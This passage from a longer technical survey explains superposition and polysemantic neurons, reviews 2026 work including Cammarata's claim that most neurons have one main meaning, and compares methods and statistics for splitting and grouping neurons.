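Without the ReLU, a negative overlap does as much harm as a positive one, and representing more than m features never helps. Linear versions of the model learned only the m most important features. With the ReLU, a negative overlap does no harm when only one feature is on, because the ReLU turns the negative output into zero. A negative bias can also remove the effect of small positive overlaps.

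The simplest case stores two features in one dimension, with W = (1, −1), so h = x1 − x2. The model decodes feature 1 as ReLU(h) and feature 2 as ReLU(−h). Shi and colleagues work this case out for features that are independently 1 with probability p and otherwise 0. The decoding is perfect unless both features are on, when h is 0 and the model misses both. The average total squared error is therefore 2p². Storing one feature perfectly and always guessing the average for the other gives an error of p(1 − p). If p is 0.1, the errors are 0.02 and 0.09. Superposition, which stores both features, has the lower error whenever p is below one third.

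The best weighted-sum readout of h explains only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are, while the ReLU readout explains about 99% when p is 0.01. A linear probe can therefore recover a feature poorly even when a single nonlinear step recovers it almost perfectly.

#### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage and colleagues trained a model with two hidden dimensions on five features of varying importance. When the features were always on, it represented only the two most important ones, each in its own dimension. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it represented four features as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, with their directions arranged as a pentagon.

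In a regular pentagon with arrows of length 1, neighbouring directions are 72° apart and overlap by cos 72° = 0.31. Non-neighbouring directions are 144° apart and overlap by cos 144° = −0.81. The table gives the model's outputs when only feature 1 is on, and when only features 1 and 3 are on.

| Feature | Score, only 1 on | Output, no bias | Output, bias −0.31 | Score, 1 and 3 on | Output, bias −0.31 |
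|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| 3 | −0.81 | 0 | 0 | 0.19 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.81 | 0 | 0 | −0.50 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0 | −0.50 | 0 |

With one feature on, ReLU removes the two large negative overlaps, and a bias of −0.31 removes the small positive ones. The bias also lowers the output for the true feature from 1 to 0.69. Longer arrows could correct this for one value of the feature, but not for all values. When features 1 and 3 are both on, their arrows add up to an arrow in the direction of feature 2, so the model outputs only feature 2, which is off.

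This failure matters less when features are sparse, because they are less often on together. Among inputs with at least one of the five features on, 61% have exactly one on at 80% sparsity, 80% at 90% sparsity, and 98% at 99% sparsity. Elhage and colleagues found that as sparsity and importance change, the best way to handle an extra feature switches abruptly between leaving it out, storing it in superposition, and giving it its own dimension.

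Directions can overlap much less in a wide layer than in a pentagon. Two random directions in m dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√m, which is 0.0125 for the 6,400 neurons in a layer of GPT-2 XL. The number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit into a space grows exponentially with its dimension. But small overlaps add up. If 100 random directions were active at once, their combined interference with another direction would typically be about 0.125, so most features must be off most of the time even in a wide layer.

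In the toy model, training produced superposition, but the experimenters had defined the features and made them sparse. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear what carries over to real networks, and they suspect that the neat geometric shapes are at least partly specific to the toy model.

### Polysemanticity without superposition

Superposition is one explanation for the polysemanticity that researchers observe in neurons. If a layer represents more features than it has neurons, each along its own direction, at least one neuron must contribute to at least two features. But polysemantic neurons can also occur in a layer with enough neurons for every feature to have its own, so finding them doesn't establish superposition.

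#### Rotated and combined features

The two features turned by 45 degrees are an example. Both neurons receive input from both features, but the features' directions are still at right angles. A single rotation gives each feature its own axis, so Shi and colleagues do not count this as superposition. No rotation can do this for the pentagon's five features, because there are only two axes.

Sometimes mixing is also what the task requires. A network that multiplies two numbers could use

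xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4

and approximate each square with several ReLU neurons. Each of those neurons would respond to both x and y, which may have nothing to do with each other. There are only two features, so nothing is short of space. One could reasonably reply that x + y is the real feature and that each neuron represents it cleanly.

#### Nonlinear codes

Superposition, as Elhage and colleagues describe it, assumes that each feature has a direction. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) doesn't rely on single directions, and identifies this as the main difference between the two accounts. In Othello-GPT, disc colour depended on whether two other features agreed, which shows what a code without a single direction for a feature could look like. In the two-neuron network, h1 is 1 when exactly one input is on and 2 when both are, so a single neuron can mean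 different things at different levels of activation, and finding better directions would not remove this ambiguity.

#### Accidents of initialisation

Some neurons may become polysemantic just because of the random weights they have when training starts. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) describes a result by Lecomte and colleagues, who showed mathematically that random starting weights can make features collide in the same neuron even when neurons outnumber features. Suppose each of 100 features ends up in whichever of 1,000 neurons suited it best at the start. Each of the 4,950 pairs of features has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending up in the same neuron, so about five pairs will share one.

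If polysemanticity is an accident of this kind, a different starting point should easily remove it. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022), models that started with negative biases became about as monosemantic as the best model trained with a penalty on neuron activations, and did better on the task. Some of the polysemanticity in those toy models was evidently avoidable. Superposition is harder to remove, because giving every feature its own neuron requires either more neurons or fewer features.

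### When training produces one-concept neurons

#### A language model with eight active neurons

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained language models whose neurons are readable by design, then compressed one of their layers. Their main model has five layers and was trained on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories generated by GPT-4. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons. For every token, it keeps the eight largest activations and sets the rest to zero.

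To score each neuron, a language model described the passages that most activated it, then used the description to sort 20 new passages into the ten that activated the neuron and the ten that did not. Random guessing would score about 0.5.

| Model | Neurons per layer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, narrow | 256 | 0.565 |
| Ordinary, same prediction loss as the sparse model | 1,024 | 0.605 |
| Ordinary, same width as the sparse model | 8,192 | 0.667 |
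| Sparse | 8,192 | 0.866 |

Extra width made neurons slightly more readable, and limiting the number of active neurons helped much more. The test is easier than it may sound, since half of its passages activate the neuron, while an average neuron in the sparse model is inactive on 99.9% of tokens. However, Korznikov and colleagues also inspected 20 random neurons at several strengths of activation, and each responded to something specific, such as planning verbs or loud noises. The more readable sparse model needed eight times as many neurons as the ordinary model to predict text equally well.

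They then trained a dense MLP with 1,024 neurons, and no limit on how many could be active, to imitate one of the sparse MLPs. For each sparse neuron, they measured the average activation of every dense neuron while the sparse one was active. About 20 dense neurons accounted for 80% of the total. Conversely, about 150 sparse neurons accounted for 80% of each dense neuron's activity. One dense neuron combined four patterns with no obvious connection, including body parts after "own" and time expressions after "upon".

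The figure of 20 is more informative than the 150, which mostly follows from the compression. If 8,192 sparse neurons each use about 20 of 1,024 dense ones, the average dense neuron must serve about 160 sparse ones. A completely even spread would have needed 819 dense neurons to reach 80%, so the imitation spread each concept over a fairly small set.

The dense neurons' weights also reflected the mixture. A weighted average of the sparse neurons' weights had a cosine similarity of about 0.60 with the dense neuron's own weights, compared with 0.15 for a shuffled version. Sparse neurons that were often active together also mapped to similar sets of dense neurons. This result is less convincing, because the averages for two such neurons come partly from the same inputs and would tend to be similar anyway.

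The experiment is good evidence that compression can turn readable neurons into polysemantic ones in a model of real language. It is weaker evidence that ordinary models become polysemantic this way, since nobody trains them to imitate a wider sparse network. The model is also very small, and its neurons mostly respond to surface patterns and simple story elements.

#### Neurons that specialise in clusters

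Neurons that each carry one concept can also appear without any rule that limits how many neurons are active. Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026), in *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, trained MLPs with one hidden layer of 4,096 neurons on artificial data. Each input was a list of 60 numbers and belonged to one of 25 clusters. In cluster c, the number at position c was close to 1, the others in the first 25 positions were close to 0, and the correct output was a nonlinear function of the number at position 25 + c. The network therefore had to identify each input's cluster, without being given cluster labels, and then use the number at the matching position.

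A neuron can handle both jobs for one cluster. For example, the neuron

ReLU(5·x_c + x_{25+c} − 4)

receives about 1 + x_{25+c} inside cluster c, so it can respond to the relevant number. Outside the cluster it receives about −4 + x_{25+c}, which is almost always negative, so it stays silent.

Abedsoltan and colleagues called a neuron specialised if its weights pointed almost entirely towards the two numbers that matter for one cluster. They then calculated the share of each specialised neuron's activity, measured as average squared activation, that came from that cluster. A neuron equally active on all 25 clusters would get 4% from each. The last column is the product of the two percentages before it.

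| Nonlinear function | Neurons in use | Specialised | Of these, over half of activity from one cluster | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3,879 | 16% | 66% | 10% |
| GELU | 431 | 78% | 46% | 36% |
| ReGLU | 406 | 44% | 96% | 42% |
| SwiGLU | 249 | 58% | 72% | 41% |

GELU is a smooth function similar to ReLU, while ReGLU and SwiGLU multiply two weighted sums after applying a nonlinear function to one of them. No network with randomised weights produced specialised neurons, so chance does not explain the result. But neurons that met both criteria were a minority in every network.

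A neuron whose weights are specialised for one cluster can still be active in others. The neuron ReLU(x_c + x_{25+c}) has nonzero weights only on the two inputs for cluster c, but without a negative bias it is active in every cluster, and only about 14% of its activity comes from cluster c.

Specialisation also helped the networks learn. As the number of clusters grew, the networks continued to outperform methods that look for one small set of directions for all inputs. Abedsoltan and colleagues also proved, in a simplified setting, that the number of examples needed can grow much more slowly with the number of clusters for an MLP than for those methods.

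These conditions are close to ideal for one-concept neurons. The network has thousands of neurons for 25 clusters, the clusters are well separated, and every input belongs to exactly one. In real text, a single token can be a plural noun, part of a recipe and in French. Spare neurons are probably not enough to produce one-concept neurons there. The ordinary language model with 8,192 neurons per layer had as many as the sparse model, but its neurons were still much harder to describe.

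## Whether neurons that look mixed have one main meaning

A neuron looks polysemantic when the inputs that activate it seem unrelated, but an observer may miss what they have in common. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay Goodfire published on 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata argues that researchers, himself included, often made this mistake. He thinks most neurons have one main meaning, and that even the best-known example of a mixed neuron responds to inputs with a common theme that nobody had spotted.

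### The cat-and-car neuron

That neuron, 4e:55, belongs to InceptionV1, an image network that Google built in 2014. In 2020 Chris Olah, Cammarata and others presented it as a clear case of one neuron mixing unrelated concepts. According to the original description, quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, the neuron responds to "cat faces, fronts of cars, and cat legs".

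Cammarata later searched the same grid of pictures for one thing they might all show and almost immediately found a V shape, according to extracts reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi. A cat's face narrows to a point, and so does the front of a car seen at an angle. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that pool-table corners and the noses of bullet trains also activate the neuron, while round shapes inhibit it. According to Hindustan Times, the neuron does not fire for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

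The pool table and the train are the best evidence for the label "V shape", because "cat or car" gives no reason to expect a response to either. But the new label does not clearly fit all the evidence. Cat legs, the third item in the original description, are not obviously V-shaped. A dobermann has a narrow muzzle and often pointed ears, so someone who knew only the label could easily have predicted that the neuron would fire for it.

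Cammarata has also softened the claim. He first wrote that this was a V-shape neuron, not a cat-and-car neuron. According to Head Topics, a 30 October revision says that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which have the V shape in common. The two claims differ because a pure V detector should respond just as strongly to a V shape in a pool table as to an equally pointed one in a cat.

By Cammarata's count, InceptionV1 has more than a hundred neurons that look mixed but each detect a pose shared by cars, dogs and other objects. He suggests trying to describe a neuron without using groups of nouns. Network Dissection has a related weakness, since its labels include objects, parts and textures but no poses. Mu and Andreas had the same problem with their apparent detector for vertical rails.

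### Recursive generalization

Cammarata doesn't claim that every neuron has a single theme as simple as a V. He attributes most of the remaining mixture to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts with one pattern and branches out to related ones during training. One neuron in a language model detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself". Each pattern is obviously linked to the one before, but the last doesn't contain "iy".

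Superposition would also make a neuron respond to several things, but they would be unrelated things that share the neuron because they rarely occur together and so rarely interfere. Under recursive generalization, things share a neuron because they are similar, so the two explanations make different predictions. If "diy" and "do it yourself" share a neuron because they are related, they should often appear in the same texts, and saved copies of the model from early in training should show the neuron responding to "iy" before it responds to the phrase.

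The second prediction may be hard to check because a function can move between neurons. *Representational drift in a code model* (2026) found that, in a model trained on code, the set of neurons responsible for a behaviour kept changing after the behaviour had stabilised.

One of Cammarata's examples is more convincing than the V shape. A neuron in a frontier language model fired mostly on "pr", but also on some Bengali and on web addresses containing Base64, a code that turns data into letters, digits and a few symbols. He expected an arbitrary mixture. But when he decoded the addresses, he found words with "pr", and he also found a connection to "pr" when he translated the Bengali.

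Base64 decoding has only one right answer, so the result does not depend on how generously someone interprets the text. The encoding also suggests how the neuron could have learned the link. Base64 works on blocks of three characters, and a block made of "pr" and any lower-case letter always begins with "cHJ". For example, "pro" becomes "cHJv" and "pre" becomes "cHJl". The model could have learned "cHJ" as another spelling of "pr". The Bengali is weaker evidence, since a translator can often choose between words like "problem" and "difficulty".

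### The audits of 2026

Cammarata's figures come from samples of neurons that he examined with the help of current AI tools. He calls the audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, preliminary. The table also includes OpenAI's 2023 result, for which GPT-4 wrote descriptions of neurons and then tried to predict their activations from those descriptions.

| Model | What was counted | Criterion | Result |
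|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 2023 | All 307,200 neurons | Description predicts activations with a score above 0.7 | 1.7% |
| GPT-2 XL, 2026 | 500 random neurons | One main meaning | About 70% |
| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | Neuron "poles" | One main job, often with small related offshoots | About 90% |

About another 7% of the poles in Qwen3-32B had two related functions, and 2–4% were not yet understood. Cammarata reports similar results for much larger models, including Kimi K3, and says that bigger models learn narrower neurons, which are easier to recognise.

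A "pole" is apparently one side of a neuron's range, positive or negative. Qwen3's neurons can activate strongly in either direction, so each side may have its own meaning. GPT-2's activations never fall below about −0.17, so only the positive side matters much. A Qwen3 neuron with one meaning on its positive side and an unrelated one on its negative side would count as two poles with one meaning each, though many people would call the neuron mixed. Even if no neuron were like this, finding that 90% of poles have one meaning would not imply that 90% of neurons have one meaning on each side. If the two sides were independent, only 81% of neurons would.

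#### Why 1.7% did not become 90%

Press reports often compare the 2023 and 2026 numbers, but as thezvi points out, nobody has shown a rise from 1.7% to 90% in a like-for-like comparison. The two GPT-2 XL figures are at least for the same network, so the rise between them must come from better tools, a different criterion, or both.

The 2023 test measured how well a description predicts a neuron's activations, while the 2026 audits checked whether the neuron has one central theme. This difference in criterion alone could account for much of the difference in their results. If a description of a neuron's main meaning predicts its activations with a correlation of 0.6, it accounts for 36% of the variance and fails the 2023 threshold. The neuron may still have one main meaning, with offshoots of that meaning and weak activity making up the rest. A neuron that responds to two unrelated things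 could pass the 2023 test without having one main meaning, because a description that names both might score 0.8.

Sampling error is a minor problem by comparison. With 500 neurons, the 95% margin of error around 70% is about four percentage points. A stricter judge could easily change the figure by more than that, though the size of the change is unknown.

#### The companion paper

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, Goodfire, November 2026) studied a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and found evidence that the model's computations rely on small numbers of neurons. It also used the small circuits around each neuron to work out the neuron's role, and produced short descriptions that predict when the neuron is strongly active. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, by other Goodfire researchers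 (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026), summarises these results.

Prediction is a better test than judging whether a set of examples has something in common, because a wrong description gives wrong predictions. But descriptions usually do best on strong activations. In the 2023 work, far fewer neurons passed the threshold when the test used only random passages. The companion paper is therefore better evidence that neurons have a main meaning than that this meaning covers most of what they do.

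### What "one main meaning" leaves out

People outside interpretability received the essay unusually warmly. Some OpenAI employees called it a historic moment, while several interpretability researchers thought it was merely fine. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, though hopeful, concedes that Cammarata may be right about his finding but wrong about what it means.

Neel Nanda called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. He thinks Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely, and several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him.

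Cammarata proposes that a neuron with two or three meanings should count as one neuron with a few grouped meanings, because they are probably similar from the network's point of view. If the only evidence of this similarity is that the meanings share a neuron, no neuron could ever count as mixed, so the claim needs separate evidence. For example, one could leave the neuron out and check whether the rest of the layer responds similarly to the two kinds of input.

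Grouping concepts in one neuron can also harm the network. *MonoQPM* (2026) studied image classifiers designed to be readable and reports that polysemanticity reliably appears when there are more relevant concepts than neurons and each output draws on many neurons. Splitting mixed features into separate concepts reduced interference and made the classifier better at conformal prediction, which means giving a short list of answers that contains the right one at a guaranteed rate. This improvement suggests that the mixed concepts differed in ways that mattered to the classifier.

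*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the model's early layers. A sparse autoencoder is an added network that rebuilds a layer's activations from a few active directions. This revealed curve detectors that were not apparent in any individual neuron and that filled gaps in the known set. It also split some polysemantic neurons into parts with clearer meanings. So even if every neuron in these layers had one main meaning, a list of those meanings would miss some of the features.

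#### Rare meanings and combinations

Nanda's other objection, in Hindustan Times, is that understanding part of a neuron's behaviour doesn't guarantee understanding all of it. If someone checks 300 random passages that activate a neuron and all of them fit its label, a second meaning could still account for up to about 1% of the passages that activate the neuron. At that rate, a sample of 300 would miss the second meaning about 5% of the time, since (1 − 0.01)³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. Missing it hardly affects a general picture of the network, but is a serious problem if the aim is to rule out rare and dangerous behaviour.

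Some neurons failed the audit. If 30% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL lack one main meaning, that is about 92,000 neurons in a small model from 2019. Even complete labels would not describe what neurons do in combination, which was Nanda's worry about the neuron for pointed objects.

Cammarata answers that each part of a network we understand makes the rest easier to understand, just as each solved clue in a crossword constrains its neighbours. He suggests that explaining the whole network may therefore be easier than explaining only the parts people care about. He also expects a broad idea such as "deception" to break down into smaller building blocks that nobody will find without looking at the neurons. These hopes are reasonable, and he calls the more ambitious ones speculative. But a crossword exposes mistakes because wrong letters clash, and a neuron label loose enough to fit almost any set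 of examples won't clash with anything. The benefit therefore depends on having precise labels to begin with.

### Telling a real theme from an invented one

A person or a language model that tries hard enough can find something in common between almost any two things. Cats, cars and pool tables are V-shaped, but they also have corners, are found indoors or in garages, and are things people pay to maintain. Chains of association make this even easier. A describer who is allowed to go from "iy" to "diy" to "do it yourself" could continue to home repair, hammers and blacksmiths.

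Some of the old distrust of reading neurons directly has the same origin. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) notes that lists of neurons came without a stated threshold and that readings did not carry over from one study to another. It proposes treating a reading as a measurement, reported with its population of inputs, its unit, its resolution and a rule for when it may be used. It does not argue for either neurons or learned features as the better thing to read.

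A test of 4e:55 would have to separate the V shape from the cats and cars. Someone would first write down what counts as a V, then collect four kinds of new pictures without looking at the neuron's activations. The averages in the last column are invented.

| Pictures | If it detects Vs | If it detects cats and cars | Invented average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and cars that show a V | high | high | 8 |
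| Cats with flat ears, cars from the side | low | high | 3 |
| Pool-table corners, bullet trains | high | low | 5 |
| Snail shells, plates | low | low | 1 |

Pictures like those in the first row, which made the neuron famous, fit both labels, so they can't show which is better. In the invented data, a V raises the average activation by 4.5, from 2 to 6.5, and a cat or car raises it by 2.5, from 3 to 5.5. The V would be the better single label, but the neuron would still respond more strongly, on average, to pictures with a cat or car.

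This works for one neuron at a time. To check a whole audit, one could slip in fake neurons, each made by taking the larger of two unrelated neurons' activations. The describers would not know which were which. If they found "one main meaning" in half of the fakes, an audit result of 70% would be much less impressive. Assume they always pass a truly single-meaning neuron and pass half of the truly mixed ones. If s is the true share of single-meaning neurons, then

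s + 0.5(1 − s) = 0.7

and s is 0.4, not 0.7. If they never found a single meaning in a fake, the 70% could stand. The idea is the same as in Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, which measured how much a probe could learn without help from the layer.

### Dividing a mixed neuron

If a neuron really has several meanings, researchers can try to split it into parts and describe each part separately. The methods differ mainly in what they use to make the split.

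#### By what feeds it

For each image that strongly activates a neuron, PURE (Dreyer et al., 2024) estimates how much each neuron in the layer below contributed to the activation. It then groups images for which these contributions are similar. If the images form two groups, the method treats the neuron as two virtual neurons, each with its own inputs.

This could also test Cammarata's reading of 4e:55. In a simplified example, the neuron has three inputs, for slanted edges, fur and headlights. If it responds mainly to the V shape, a cat might contribute (6, 1, 0) and a car (6, 0, 1). These points are only 1.4 apart, so they would fall into one group. If the neuron instead has separate routes for cats and cars, the contributions might be (1, 6, 0) and (1, 0, 6), which are 8.5 apart. The activation is 7 in all four cases, so we cannot tell from the output alone which explanation is right.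 Even a single group would not fully show that the neuron has one main meaning, because the lower neuron for slanted edges might itself be mixed.

#### By its weights

ROTATE, a 2026 method for language models, needs no example texts. It starts from a neuron's weights and scores every token in the vocabulary against them. It then rotates the weight vector to find directions whose scores are concentrated on a few tokens. It measures concentration by kurtosis, which is high when a few extreme values account for most of a distribution's spread.

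With a vocabulary of 1,000 tokens, a direction that gives 10 tokens a score of 1 and the rest 0 has a kurtosis of about 98. If a neuron's weights combine two such directions, one for 10 football words and one for 10 cooking words, the mixture has a kurtosis of about 48. A search for directions with high kurtosis will therefore tend to separate the two sets of words.

Because ROTATE doesn't use a dataset, it avoids the problem Bolukbasi and colleagues found, where the top examples look alike only because they come from the same collection. But it can find only parts that are visible as sets of tokens, so it could miss a part that works mainly by influencing later neurons.

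#### Whether the parts prove a mixture

*DUNE* (2026) also divides neurons into subunits, and its results show how hard they are to interpret. It gives three examples from one layer of Gemma 3 270M, a small Google language model. The score is an automated rating of how well a description fits the neuron.

| Neuron | Responds to | Score | Subunits | Subunits evaluated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 139 | Web styling, conversational prose | 0.64 | 24 | 8 |
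| 331 | Chemistry, biology, software | 0.79 | 19 | 4 |
| 543 | Mathematical notation, everyday prose | 0.93 | 24 | 6 |

The subunits respond to more specific patterns, such as music releases, cell biology and sports scores. Neuron 543 had the highest score of the three but still seems mixed. Either the scoring is too lenient, or the description covers a theme that the two kinds of text share.

Splitting a neuron into more specific parts also does not show that it is mixed. A neuron that responds only to dogs would split into poodles, terriers and sheepdogs. To show that a neuron is mixed, the parts have to be less related to each other than the parts of an ordinary concept are. Cammarata and his critics could look at the same 24 subunits and disagree about whether they belong to one theme.

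#### As a weighted sum of concepts

*Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, by Oikarinen and Weng (2024), avoids having to choose between one meaning and several. It describes a neuron's activation as

a(x) ≈ w₁c₁(x) + w₂c₂(x) + …

where c₁(x) is how strongly the first concept is present in input x and w₁ is its weight. The description is good if the sum predicts the neuron's activation on new images, weak activations included. With enough concepts the formula could fit any neuron on the images used to choose the weights, so it needs both new images and a limit on the number of concepts.

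For the invented data on 4e:55, with 1 for present and 0 for absent and a constant added, the best fit is

a ≈ 0.75 + 4.5 × (V shape) + 2.5 × (cat or car)

It predicts 7.75, 3.25, 5.25 and 0.75 for the four kinds of picture, each within 0.25 of the average. A V-only description would predict 6.5 for pictures with a V and 2 for pictures without one, missing the average by 1 or 1.5 each time.

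## What makes a set of neurons a group

Oikarinen and Weng describe one neuron as a weighted sum of several concepts. One can also go the other way and describe one concept as a set of several neurons. There are four main ways to decide which neurons belong together:

- Co-active neurons are active on the same inputs more often than chance predicts.
- Same-label neurons have matching descriptions, such as "wheel".
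- Joint-effect neurons together change the same output, such as the score for "car".
- A direction gives every neuron in the layer a weight, which can be zero or negative.

These definitions can produce different groups. Suppose an image classifier has a neuron for number plates, one for wheels seen from the side and one for wheels seen from the front. The number-plate neuron is often active together with a wheel neuron but has a different label. The two wheel neurons have the same label but may rarely be active together, because most photographs show a car from one angle. All three raise the score for "car", so they belong to the same joint-effect group. A neuron for hooves that lowers the score also belongs to that group, though it shares neither inputs nor a label with the others.

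The idea of co-active groups goes back to the psychologist Donald Hebb. In *The Organization of Behavior* (1949), he proposed that nerve cells that are repeatedly active together strengthen their connections and form a "cell assembly", in which activity in some cells sets off the rest. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) cites a paper whose title question is the choice between Barlow's single detectors and Hebb's assemblies. Only part of Hebb's idea applies to the networks discussed here, because neurons in the same MLP have no connections to each other. They can be active together only because of what they receive from earlier layers.

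A group can even have one concept and almost no co-activation. Li, Jia and Wang (2016), in *Automatic Discoveries of Physical and Semantic Concepts via Association Priors*, made the neurons within a group compete. If z_i is the weighted sum that neuron i receives, its activation is

a_i = e^(z_i) / (1 + Σ e^(z_k))

where the sum runs over the group. The activations add up to less than 1, so at most one can be close to 1, and all of them can be near zero. In the first layer, the neurons in a group tended to become variations of each other, such as edges at different angles. Together they cover edges at any angle, but a search for neurons that are active together would miss them.

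### Three neurons and three concepts

A group of neurons can identify something that no member identifies alone. In the toy code from earlier, each pair of three neurons stands for one thing, so each neuron takes part in representing two things, and it takes both neurons in a pair to identify which one is represented.

| Present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
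| B | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose the concepts are equally common and never occur together. Neuron 1 is active for A and C, so its precision as a detector of A is one half. Every neuron likewise has a precision of one half for each of its two concepts. But A is the only concept for which neurons 1 and 2 are both active, so as a pair they detect A perfectly.

The code fails when A and B occur together, because all three neurons are then active and anyone reading the pairs will also report C.

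How much this matters depends on how often concepts coincide. If each concept occurs independently with probability p, the pair for A is active when A is present or when B and C are both present. Its precision is 1/(1 + p(1 − p)), or 92% at p = 0.1. The pair is still a much better detector than neuron 1 alone, which has a precision of 53% at the same p.

Three neurons can represent three concepts if A activates the first and second, B the second and third, and C the first and third, each with an activation of 1. When A and B are both present, all three neurons are active, so C can be falsely reported. Weighting the neurons can prevent this if their activations add up. Weights of 1, 1 and −1 give a score of 2 for A alone and 0 for B or C alone. Weights of 1, −1 and 1 give a score of 2 for C alone and 0 for A or B alone. A and B together produce activations of (1, 2, 1), so the score for C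 is 1 − 2 + 1 = 0, which is correct. If no neuron can exceed 1, the activations are (1, 1, 1), every concept scores 1, and the weights can't show which concepts are present.

The direction for A also includes neuron 3, which is never active when only A is present. Its inactivity helps rule out B and C, so a list of the neurons that respond to A would omit useful information. Matrix factorization and related methods look for such directions without labels.

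### How often neurons fire together

If the three concepts never coincide, each neuron is active with probability 2p and any two are active together with probability p. Independent neurons with the same frequencies would be active together with probability 4p². The usual correlation for on/off variables, the phi coefficient, is then

φ = (p − 4p²) / (2p(1 − 2p)) = (1 − 4p) / (2 − 4p)

| p | Active together | Expected by chance | Ratio | φ |
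|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0004 | 25 | 0.49 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 2.5 | 0.375 |
| 1/4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 | 0 |
| 1/3 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.75 | −0.5 |

The correlation changes sign at p = 1/4, although the code stays the same. At p = 1/3, a researcher who clustered neurons by positive correlation would group no two of them together, and so would miss all three groups.

The correlation is negative because the concepts exclude each other. If they were independent, φ would be (1 − p)/(2 − p), which is positive for any p below 1. The problem is therefore most likely to arise with a few common categories that exclude each other, such as the main parts of speech.

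#### Neurons that fire often

A more common problem is that neurons that are active on most tokens will often be active together even when they are unrelated. *Darkness Visible* (2026) lists seven neurons in a language model that are active on between 79% and 91% of tokens. The most frequently active, at 91.4%, seems to track lists and other sequences. Another, at 88.4%, is active in the middle of clauses. Even if these two were independent, they would be active together on about 81% of tokens.

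Researchers use several measures of co-activation, which account differently for how often each neuron is active. For two neurons, let a be the number of inputs on which both are active, b the number on which only the first is active, c the number on which only the second is active, and d the number on which neither is active.

- Simple matching is (a + d) / (a + b + c + d).
- Jaccard similarity is a / (a + b + c).
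- The Dice coefficient is 2a / (2a + b + c).
- The overlap coefficient is a divided by the number of inputs that activate the less active neuron.

The table compares them with φ for three invented pairs.

| Pair | Matching | Jaccard | Dice | Overlap | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busy and unrelated (each active on 80%) | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Rare and unrelated (each active on 1%) | 0.98 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
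| Rare and related (each on 1%, together on 0.5%) | 0.99 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.49 |

Simple matching counts inputs on which both neurons are inactive as agreement, so almost any two rarely active neurons score as similar. Jaccard, Dice and overlap ignore those inputs, but they score the unrelated pair of frequently active neurons above the related pair. Only φ is zero for both unrelated pairs.

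*The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) compared these five measures on about 16,000 features that a sparse autoencoder found in Gemma-2-2B. The researchers clustered the features by how often they occurred together, then checked whether features in the same cluster also had similar directions. Clusters based on φ matched the directions best, though all five measures produced a cluster for code and mathematics. This is decent evidence for φ, because the clustering did not use the directions.

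However, they counted two features as co-occurring if both were active anywhere in the same block of 256 tokens, even if they were never active on the same token. Groups found with a window this long will tend to share a type of document, while groups found with a one-token window respond to the same word or phrase.

#### Strong evidence of a weak association

Shilov and colleagues correct for frequency with a z-score, which measures how far a pair's count exceeds what the neurons' separate frequencies predict. They count how often two neurons are both important to a prediction, rather than how often both are active, but the frequency problem is the same. A simple version is

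z = (n − E) / √E, with E = N·f₁·f₂

where n is the number of times the pair coincides, N the number of prompts, and f₁ and f₂ the neurons' frequencies. In ten million prompts, two neurons with frequencies of 1% should coincide 1,000 times. If they coincide 1,300 times, z is about 9.5, which would pass Shilov and colleagues' threshold of 8. But φ is only 0.003. A high z-score shows that an association is very unlikely to be chance, but with this much data the association can still be tiny.

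Rare neurons can get a high z-score from only a few coincidences. If each has a frequency of 1 in 10,000, the expected number of coincidences is 0.1, and three are enough for a z-score of about 9. Shilov and colleagues therefore also require at least five coincidences. They also remove 17 "always on" neurons from their groups, each of which is among the most important neurons on more than 20% of prompts.

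### Neurons in more than one group

Correcting for frequency doesn't solve the three-neuron example. At p = 0.1, all three pairs have the same positive correlation. Many clustering methods put each neuron in exactly one group, so they can't return the three overlapping pairs. They can only group all three neurons together, group one pair and leave the third neuron out, or separate all three.

Modularity, a common score for choosing among clusterings, favours the first option. For each group, it takes the share of all similarity that lies between the group's members and subtracts the share expected by chance, which is the square of the members' share of the total. With equal similarities, the results are:

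- all three together: 1 − 1 = 0
- one pair and one single neuron: 1/3 − (4/9 + 1/9) = −2/9
- three single neurons: 0 − 3/9 = −1/3

The winning group is active for A, B and C. Someone describing it would probably call it polysemantic and might conclude that grouping doesn't help, even though every pair of neurons in it has one clear meaning.

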